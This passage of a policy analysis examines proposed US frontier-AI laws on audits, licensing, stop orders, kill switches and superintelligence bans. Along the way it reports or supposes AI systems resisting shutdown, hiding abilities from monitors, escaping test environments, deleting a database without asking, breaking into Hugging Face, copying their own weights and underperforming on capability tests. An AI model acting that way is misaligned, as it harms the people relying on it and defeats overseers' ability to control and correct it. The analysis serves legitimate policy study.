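A stronger remedy would be for a public body to assign the verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient verifier, but much of the competition that supporters want would also be lost. According to Lau and colleagues, the administration was considering in July a watchdog modeled on the one for stockbrokers. That watchdog could in principle play this role, provided that the companies did not control it.

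The need for expertise creates another conflict of interest. King hopes that former engineers from the major AI companies will set up verification organizations. They know where to look for problems, but they may also hold shares in a former employer or want to return to one. Excluding them all would leave auditors less able to understand what they audit.

### Few firms and no settled standards

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently weren't sure that a market for verifiers would develop. The bill's July text directs the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many licensed organizations exist, whether they can meet demand and what prevents others from entering the market. The adequacy duty does not start until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first organization that has capacity to take on a client.

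That delay protects companies from a duty they cannot meet. It also would let an administration hostile to the law hold up the adequacy checks by licensing nobody. A fixed start date, with government evaluators as a fallback, would prevent this, though the government is short of evaluators too. The bill lets organizations subcontract specialized work, so a cybersecurity firm would not have to employ its own virologists. The firm that signs the report remains responsible for all of it.

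Even a well-staffed audit firm needs standards to audit against. The Illinois phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, as do the FRONTIER Act's references to "material weakness" and a lead partner who signs the report. Financial auditors can check a company's books against detailed rules on when a sale counts as revenue, but frontier safety auditors have no equally settled rules on how many attempts to bypass a safeguard are enough, or how far below a danger threshold a test score should fall.

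This is a serious problem for judging adequacy but a smaller one for a compliance audit, which can measure the company against its own framework if that framework is specific. The July bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for assessments. The accord sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and leaves the signatories to agree on standards at regular meetings. The companies would therefore write the rules that their own auditors apply.

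### Access and false assurance

An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show can easily miss a problem. The FRONTIER Act deals with this better than the other measures. Its compliance auditors would get unredacted documents and access to staff and systems, and its verification organizations would get similar access on request. If a developer materially limits a verification organization's access, the organization would have to describe the limit in its report.

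The protection is weaker for compliance audits. A developer may make those auditors work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking to guard secrets. These are reasonable precautions against espionage, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes. Illinois promises "reasonably necessary" access, which could lead to arguments over individual requests. The accord's four layers include no access terms.

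Audits can also make people more confident than the evidence allows. In Illinois, passing an independent safety audit will mean that a developer substantially complied with a law that lets it choose its own danger thresholds, but a customer may assume that somebody tested the model and found it safe. The accord's signatories encourage the same confusion when they write that the four layers would give the public confidence that "the technology is operating as intended." The outside auditor checks only the controls, which may work as designed and still detect a danger too late.

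Developers could reduce this risk by stating at the top of each published summary what the auditor did and did not examine. The FRONTIER Act's compliance report must already describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, but a reader of a one-page summary is unlikely to read that description.

### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters accept that AI safety is hard to measure and see this as a reason to license several verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the model, argues that rules fixed in law will fall behind the technology. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to compete and be "accountable for real-world outcomes." The law would set a single public standard, verifiers would keep improving their methods, and the government would revoke the licenses of verifiers whose work failed.

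King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In King's view, each verifier would build a track record, and developers would avoid any known to be incompetent, slow or expensive. But a developer in a hurry may also avoid a verifier known to be strict. Competition would reward rigor only if verifiers worried more about losing their licenses than about losing clients.

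A clean track record is also weak evidence that a verifier is careful, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careless verifier has five clients, each with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every year. The chance that none of them has a catastrophe in ten years is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, so the verifier's record would probably look as good as a careful competitor's.

The July bill has a better way to catch poor work, which is to let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. If officials ordered these assessments at random and assigned them to a competitor, a verifier would have to expect that its work might be checked long before a disaster. Officials could also compare the verifier's reports with lesser incidents, such as a model escaping a test environment.

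Verifiers would face little other legal pressure. The bill protects a licensed organization from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it assessed, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A small firm might refuse the work without some protection, since insurers are unlikely to cover it for a billion-dollar disaster. But the protection also covers ordinary carelessness, which makes it harder to call verifiers accountable for outcomes.

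Groups that support the bill also want changes. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" but wanted further improvements, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Fathom's priority is to give the government more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. The July text is weak on this point. A developer faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it denies a verifier access or fails to answer a report, but the bill sets no specific fine for refusing a recommended fix. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations made the fix compulsory, the company could explain its refusal on time, publish the summary and keep the model in use.

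## Licensing, stop orders and shutdown powers

An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but only a government order can force the developer to keep it off the market. Federal lawmakers are considering two ways to give officials this power. Licensing would bar a developer from releasing a model until officials approve it. A stop-order law would let the developer decide when to release a model, but officials could later suspend, restrict or withdraw it.

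Licensing requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough, whereas stop orders require the government to show that it is dangerous. If evaluators spend a month on a new model and still cannot tell whether it would help a novice grow a dangerous virus, the model stays off the market under licensing but remains on sale under a stop-order system. Staff shortages at the regulator delay safe models under licensing and leave dangerous ones in use under stop orders.

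Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission issue stop orders demanding that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but providers do not need approval before release. No American statute gives federal officials the power to issue stop orders or require prior approval for frontier models in particular, though five proposals would each grant at least one of these powers.

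| Proposal | What officials could do | What would trigger it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Refuse to approve a release | A developer wants to release an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Block a release, or issue an emergency order | Unacceptable danger; for emergency orders, a serious and immediate one | Commerce secretary |
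| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown | A listed type of incident that has already occurred | Homeland Security secretary |
| Thune–Klobuchar draft | Block a release | A finding that the model is unsafe | Under negotiation |

### Approval under the MONITOR Act

Of the five bills, Hashim and colleagues describe only Schiff's as a full licensing regime. How strict any licensing law is depends heavily on what happens when officials miss a deadline. Under American drug law, a company may start human trials of a new drug 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. If AI officials had 60 days and their silence counted as approval, an understaffed office would approve models that nobody had examined. If silence counted as refusal, officials could block a model by doing nothing,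 and a developer would need a way to force a decision through the courts.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets developers decide whether to release a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the commerce secretary could intervene after finding in writing that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover every frontier developer, including well-funded labs whose low revenue exempts them from the bill's audits.

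The secretary might learn of the danger from a verifier, which has 72 hours to refer such a case. The secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. According to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days and a final order would generally last up to 90 days, so a developer could lose use of a model for about 135 days before the secretary had to decide whether to renew the order. The attorney general could enforce orders in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to expedite the cases. Developers can generally challenge a federal agency's orders in court. The expiry dates also protect them, because a model returns to use unless the secretary acts again.

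The trigger is less clear than the timetable. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." In ordinary use, "imminent" suggests a disaster that is days away, but under this definition the risk only has to be present, and a risk can be present for years without any disaster. If a model created a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills more than 50 people, the secretary could say that this risk exists today, and the developer would reply that an event expected once in a thousand years is not imminent. A judge would have to choose between these readings because the definition sets no minimum probability or time period. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a minimum probability and a time period to the definition.

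### Blocking a release under the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act falls between licensing and stop orders. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, it would not require formal approval for every release, unlike MONITOR. But government evaluators would test the model before its release, so the commerce secretary could block it without waiting for evidence of danger to emerge afterward. Rep. Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said in Rep. Sara Jacobs's announcement that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

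Jacobs described the emergency power as "targeted" and limited it to models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors also promised due process, which normally means a company learns the reasons for an order and can respond to them.

The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. During that time the secretary could stop a model but would probably have no compulsory standard to measure it against and no evaluators inside the companies. The secretary would rely on CAISI's voluntary tests, company disclosures and tips from rivals, so orders would be more likely to be wrong and easier to challenge. The sponsors could reduce this problem by giving evaluators access before the standards take effect, since placing staff in a handful of companies takes less preparation than writing rules for all of them.

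### Keeping models stoppable

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has two parts, a technical duty for companies and a power for the government. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules on the technical duty. A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

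The department would also have to consider requiring milder controls, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling an ability or moving customers to an earlier version. Many businesses now depend on a few models, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the concern that an order could interrupt their operations. A hospital that uses a model to sort its records could keep working if moved to an earlier version, but it might have no substitute ready for a complete shutdown. The bill requires the department to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules.

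An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Homeland Security secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident.
3. The company complies, saves the model's weights and operating records, and tells users how the order affects them. The department then checks compliance, by inspection if necessary, and reports to Congress.
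4. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
5. The company has 60 days from the order to petition the federal appeals court in Washington.

The bill sets no deadline for the court. A model that barely meets the bill's revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day, so a mistaken two-month shutdown would cost its developer more than $80 million. A deadline would limit that loss without weakening the government's ability to act first.

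Four types of event count as covered incidents if they happen outside structured testing. In the first, the model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it hides an ability or action from a monitoring system. In the third, it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, a much lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act's. The fourth is loss of control, defined very broadly as the model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. In an August op-ed, *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) described an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database without asking. A covered model that did this could meet the definition, although any order would have to be proportionate.

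The trigger also comes too late for some dangers. If officials learned that a released model could help people make a pathogen, it is unclear whether they could issue an order before an incident occurred. The bill mentions "credible risk" only when describing controls that the department should consider requiring companies to build.

The bill's sponsors describe a wider power than its text provides. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the June controls on Anthropic's models. But the breach began in a structured test of an unreleased model, and the Anthropic case concerned a weakness in a model's safeguards, with no known disaster. The bill probably would not have authorized an order in either case. Letting the secretary act when an incident is likely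 would cover the Anthropic case, and extending the bill to failed tests would help cover the breach.

### A duty of care in the Senate

The Senate proposal would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, a general legal obligation to guard against harm, and would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. These details come from Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and others who knew about the talks.

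The duty would apply while a company was designing a model, long before officials had anything to block. It could also cover dangers that nobody had listed in advance. But a company might not learn what the duty required until a court decided a case.

The negotiators were Thune, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. By mid-September they had published no text and still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Thune will lose his post as majority leader and Cruz his chairmanship when control of the Senate changes in January, so Klobuchar's side will have more influence over any new version.

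Anthropic has circulated a draft with a different procedure. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

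Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That seems right, mainly because of the ban on action by other agencies. Requiring a judge's approval is easier to defend, because judges can issue temporary orders quickly and do not work for the administration that wants the order.

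### How the government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The administration has already taken two models off the market without any of these laws. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards) in Anthropic's Fable 5. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily. Amodei refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify removing the models for everyone.

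On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used its power to control exports of sensitive technology to order Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Anthropic said it could not identify foreign users or foreign employees in real time, so it removed public access worldwide, including for Americans.

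Legion LegalTech, a firm with developers in Canada, sued the government. Four House members from both parties asked for the legal basis of the controls. White House officials first told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible.

After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department accepted less than it had asked for. On June 26 it let about 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls completely. Anthropic said it had added a safeguard that blocked the original jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company did not keep its commitments.

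Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of organizations that officials had vetted. OpenAI had not planned any such limit but agreed. Altman told staff in a leaked memo that this was not the company's preferred way to release a model.

### Was this licensing without a statute?

The Anthropic case began as a stop order, since the government acted against models already in use. It then became much more like licensing, because Anthropic could not restore access until officials agreed, officials chose the first customers, and the company had to prove something about its safeguards. The officials' first condition was stricter than anything in the five proposals, because it required Anthropic to show that a jailbreak was impossible, which no developer can do. The OpenAI case was even closer to licensing, because officials influenced who could use a new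 model before its general release.

But neither case created a general rule. Other developers did not have to apply before releasing a model, and the June executive order rules out using its testing provisions for compulsory licensing. Export law also has a large gap as a safety tool because it restricts foreigners' access but gives the government no obvious way to stop an American from misusing a model in the United States. "Licensing without a statute" fairly describes how the government treated two companies in June, but it exaggerates the government's legal power over the rest of the industry.

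An applicant for a real license can read the criteria and appeal a refusal, but Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, said the current approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself." Ball was about to join OpenAI and had an interest in the outcome, but critics with other interests made similar complaints. Lieu called export controls a "blunt trade instrument" with no defined danger thresholds and no options between inaction and a global shutdown. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which could leave developers better off if the law came with public criteria and deadlines.

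### Delay, newcomers and China

American companies' competition with China was one of Trump's concerns when he called off the earlier version of the testing order in May, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

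A 60-day license review would not put American research 60 days behind, because the developer could train its next model during the review. The delay would still cost companies revenue, and customers might turn to Chinese models. The risk of falling behind China is a stronger argument against limits on development itself, such as a long FRONTIER Act order that halted a training run.

Licensing could also protect established companies. According to CSIS, OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful models around the time of the first international AI safety summit in 2023, and critics of licensing often suspect large companies of wanting rules that keep competitors out. The size tests in most bills would spare ordinary startups, but not a new company training models large enough to compete with the leaders. If such a company had spent $250 million on training and had expenses of $20 million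 a month, a three-month review would cost it another $60 million while it had nothing to sell. An established company could keep selling its previous model during the review. A fixed deadline for reviews would be a better way to help newcomers than an exemption, because their models could be just as dangerous.

Developers of open-weight models have a related complaint. According to Lau and colleagues, the companies that lobbied for open models in July argued that restrictions would concentrate power among a few developers and hurt small businesses that rely on cheaper Chinese models. These are real drawbacks, but they have to be weighed against the risk of releasing a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

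### The risk of political misuse

An official who can hold back a company's main product can also use that power to punish critics or reward friends. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The Brennan Center says the June controls raised questions about whether the feud had played a part in them, and the administration's allies denied that it had. It also points out that some AI developers made large donations to Trump or Trump-related projects while seeking regulatory exemptions.

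More recent reports add to the concern. CAISI, now officially named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy over the undisclosed testing framework.

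This is a better objection to licensing than the delay it causes. A licensing official can hurt a company just by putting off a decision, and the reason may never become public. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop a model only by making a written finding that a court could examine. If Congress passed one of these bills next year, Trump's appointees would run the system until January 2029. Published criteria, short deadlines and quick court review would limit what they could do. An independent commission would limit it further, provided the president could not dismiss its members at will. The risk would remain without a law, as the June controls showed.

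### Harm that cannot be undone

Lieu compares his bill to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and unsafe cars. These stop orders work reasonably well because officials can remove the product before it harms most of its users. Governments are stricter with airliners and new drugs, which need approval first, because a defect can kill many people before anyone identifies it.

Shutting down a frontier model can prevent some harms but not others. If a model on its developer's servers writes faulty software, the developer can switch it off and prevent most of the later damage. But if the model gives someone a workable plan for a biological weapon, that person still has the plan after the shutdown. Stop orders are weakest against open-weight models. Rep. Ted Lieu's office acknowledges that the AI Kill Switch Act, as written, would not affect these models, which Lieu called "a difficult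 problem."

Competition gives companies a reason to release a model before they have finished checking it. At a conference in October, Schiff said there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk. A company that spends two extra months on safety tests may lose customers to rivals that don't, so none wants to wait alone, though each might prefer that they all wait. Licensing addresses this by making all of them wait. Stop orders address it only if developers expect officials to act often enough that rushing is no longer worthwhile.

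These arguments support requiring approval for a narrower group of models than MONITOR would apparently cover. The case is strongest when a developer wants to publish the weights of a highly capable model, or when tests suggest that a model could substantially help with biological weapons. For other models, a fast stop order would prevent much of the harm with less delay and less opportunity for political pressure.

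### Models that stay inside the company

MONITOR's approval requirement and the reported Senate power both apply at release, so neither affects unreleased models, such as the one used by the agent that broke into Hugging Face. Licensing could make this problem worse. A company that expected a long review might keep its best model for its own researchers, who could use it for months with less outside scrutiny than it would get from customers.

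In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and its allies asked for more examination of models before internal and external deployment. The SAFE draft does this by requiring tests before internal use. The FRONTIER Act instead lets the commerce secretary halt development or internal use in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act contains neither provision.

The power to halt an internal model is of little use unless officials know the model is dangerous. Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face intrusion because it had an outside victim. A model that deceived its developer's staff or copied its weights to another of the company's servers might leave no evidence outside the company. Evaluators inside the company could notice, but under the SAFE draft they would probably not arrive until 18 months after the draft became law. Until then, the commerce secretary would depend largely on what developers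 and their employees chose or were legally required to report.

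## Limits on capability growth and bans on superintelligence

Some lawmakers want to control how companies develop AI as well as what they release. They mainly worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes a closed loop in which one version of a model builds a more capable second version, which then builds a third. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement.

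In August, Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The article covers a September working paper from a University of Cambridge program, whose authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Clark. The paper estimates that if nothing got in the way, AI research would progress ten times faster after about a year and a half, as Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports.

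The work that people still do limits this acceleration. If a research project required 100 days of sequential work and AI did 26 days' worth instantly, the project would still take 74 days, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90 days' worth instantly, the project would be 10 times as fast, and at 99 days it would be 100 times as fast. Most of the speedup therefore comes from automating the last few tasks.

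The loop could also slow because companies run short of data or computing power, or because training a large model takes three months or more. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos* (2026) reports that the paper calls its evidence preliminary and mixed and does not treat an "intelligence explosion" as inevitable.

If AI progress did accelerate sharply, rules on release would come too late. At ten times today's pace, the industry would make 600 days' worth of present-day progress during a 60-day release review. A company could be using a much stronger successor internally before officials finished reviewing the original model.

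### A speed limit in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI require limits on capability growth or on the inputs to development, and specified levels of human oversight. These are three ways to slow a company down, and each would need a different measurement.

Officials could measure a model's capability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. In early 2025, Anthropic's models could complete tasks that took engineers a little under an hour, and by June 2026 they could complete ones that took more than a working day. That is at least three doublings in about 16 months. A cap of one doubling a year would have spread the same progress over at least three years.

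Outside evaluators can already estimate how fast models improve. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But a developer cannot know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so under a limit on capability growth it might have to stop a training run partway through or leave a finished model unused because it improved too much. The limit would also give the developer a reason to let the model do badly on the test.

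Inputs are easier to check in advance. CAISI could, for example, bar a developer from using more than three times the compute of its previous model. But a better training method could produce a large jump in capability without any extra compute. In November, California officials recommended a limit on the compute that AI systems use for research. Such a limit would address automated research more directly, but a company would have to separate that work from ordinary programming.

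A human oversight requirement could also act as a speed limit. If people had to do a tenth of the work in the 100-day project, AI could make it at most ten times as fast. Requiring only human approval would be a weaker limit, because one researcher could approve hundreds of experiments a day without understanding them. A useful rule would have to specify how much time or explanation each decision needs.

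Under any of these limits, companies could keep using AI for research. A company that reached its yearly capability limit in August could spend the rest of the year on safety work or on making its models cheaper to run. To check this, officials would need regular access to the company's records. The Cambridge paper suggests mandatory reports on the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress, research spending and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions.

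The measurements for the growth limits are not ready. In June, while criticizing a different framework, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that there were no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement. That framework left CAISI, a small agency, to develop those methods with the companies it would be measuring, and the SAFE draft would give CAISI a similar job. If the draft's 18-month delay applies to the growth limits, limits passed next March would take effect in about September 2028, a few months before the end of Clark's forecast period.

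Dario Amodei's November outline includes a simpler limit, under which a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If training takes three months and each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait would reduce the number of generations from four a year to two, but it would not limit how much each generation improved. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams.

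### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit

A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would go much further. They announced it on September 3 and introduced it on September 23, and it remains in committee. It would treat three groups of AI systems differently.

| System | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | Ban it permanently |
| Any system with a "precursor" trait | Prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying it |
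| Advanced models, reportedly those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Pause development, then require federal authorization to develop them and approval to deploy them |

The 10^25 figure comes from *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). It matches the EU's threshold, so the pause would cover both example models in the earlier compute calculations.

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. The later release, published in Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance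 across most domains. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the government, even if it is worse than people at most other things.

This is still a lower bar than the usual one. A Future of Life Institute petition, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." The sponsors' summary does not specify which humans a system must exceed. A model could easily beat an average adult in most subjects and still be worse than the best specialists, so the choice of comparison could determine whether the permanent ban applies to existing models.

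The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. A slow or understaffed department would therefore prolong the pause, whereas delays in rulemaking usually postpone restrictions. A president who opposed the law could shorten the pause by having the department quickly issue weak rules.

The department would monitor frontier models throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that the department could order companies to change or disable a system or disconnect it from the internet.

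Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which would require them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The government could also seize assets and intellectual property connected to a violation.

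### Would the bill ban models already in use?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading labs already have. The bill defines a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another involves bypassing restrictions to hack into computers.

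The wording supports the objection. The Hugging Face breach made it plain that the leading models have something close to the hacking trait. The sponsors' own release, which a prosecutor could quote in court, describes AI models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI."

A developer could defend itself better on the research trait. Anthropic says none of its systems can yet design and develop a successor entirely on its own, so a lawyer could argue that no model automates the whole process. But a model would also qualify if it greatly accelerated research, and METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic's models do. According to *2027*, a newsletter essay by therandomarchivist, OpenAI rated its 6.2 Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement. Reason is therefore probably right about the strongest models, but the argument is weaker for small models that can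 neither hack nor do useful research.

This is partly what the bill's sponsors intend. Casar said it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to replace humans in developing new AI. The more serious drafting problem is that the bill bans possession and extends criminal penalties to reckless violations. A developer may discover a hacking ability only after training a model, when it already possesses a banned system. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model with the same ability would possess one too. Such a rule could discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities. Protecting developers that promptly report such an ability and secure the model would reduce that risk.

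### Casar's narrower ban

In early November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In an interview released on November 11, he called for a "skinny bill" on the subject in the new Congress and suggested it might attract Republicans. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

The effect of a narrower law would depend almost entirely on its definition. A law that banned only systems that build their successors with no human involvement would affect no model that Anthropic has described, and a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each step. A law that used the broader bill's "greatly accelerate" test would affect the leading labs immediately. Congress could instead cap the share of research that AI does with only high-level supervision. A cap of 30 percent would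 have left Anthropic's August practice legal but prevented much further automation. Companies could dispute what counts as a unit of research, but a cap would give them a clearer rule than a ban on an undefined process.

### Enforcing a ban

The pause would be easier to enforce against the largest training runs than against those just above the threshold. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, 10^25 operations would take about 3,200 chips running for three months. A company could hide a job of that size among the other work in a large data center. Automated research would be even harder to detect, because a company could test many new methods on small models.

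The Cambridge paper proposes placing independent auditors inside some companies, as American nuclear and banking regulators do, and arranging with data centers to pause particular projects. These measures would give officials a much better chance of finding violations than prison sentences alone. The paper also warns that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except the one it favors. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* raises a similar concern about the Sanders–Casar department and doubts that the federal government could oversee technology that its own developers struggle to understand.

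The bill's supporters include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who endorsed it because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong," according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably predict a future model's dangers, so case-by-case regulation could give risky development a "stamp of approval." This is a good argument for stopping before a dangerous point, but a law would still have to define that point, and officials would need some of the same tests to identify it.

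### If other countries keep building

Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argued similarly against an earlier Sanders proposal to halt data-center construction, saying that China was not slowing down.

The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compares this to Cold War agreements. Compliance would be harder to verify than it was then, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot tell whether a data center is training a banned model. Inspectors would need access to chips and computing records, and governments would have to trust one another enough to grant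 it.

Foreign competition is a stronger objection to the open-ended pause than to the permanent ban. The pause would require American companies to stop at once, while an agreement with China could take years. An uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger Americans whichever country built it, so building it first would not protect them, and neither would an American ban if another country built one. Congress could partly resolve this problem by starting with a growth limit and tightening it if other countries accept inspections.

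### Calls for a slowdown and the antitrust problem

The heads of the leading companies have called for slower development rather than a ban. When Amodei did so in September, he warned that AI agents working together might seize the whole internet in as little as six months to a year, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed that development should slow. Trump, who had already dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax, blamed the calls on "negative forces."

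Trump repeated his position at the United Nations on September 22, saying "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Judging by how his administration uses the term, he probably meant AI in general, not the systems the bill would ban.

Critics on the other side doubt that the companies are sincere. Sanders's office said that major developers had promised to halt or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but had taken no meaningful steps to do so. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's November proposals but said that the one federal bill Anthropic had promoted contained none of them. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is some evidence of restraint.

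The companies cannot simply agree to slow down together, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Such an agreement may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. According to AP, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

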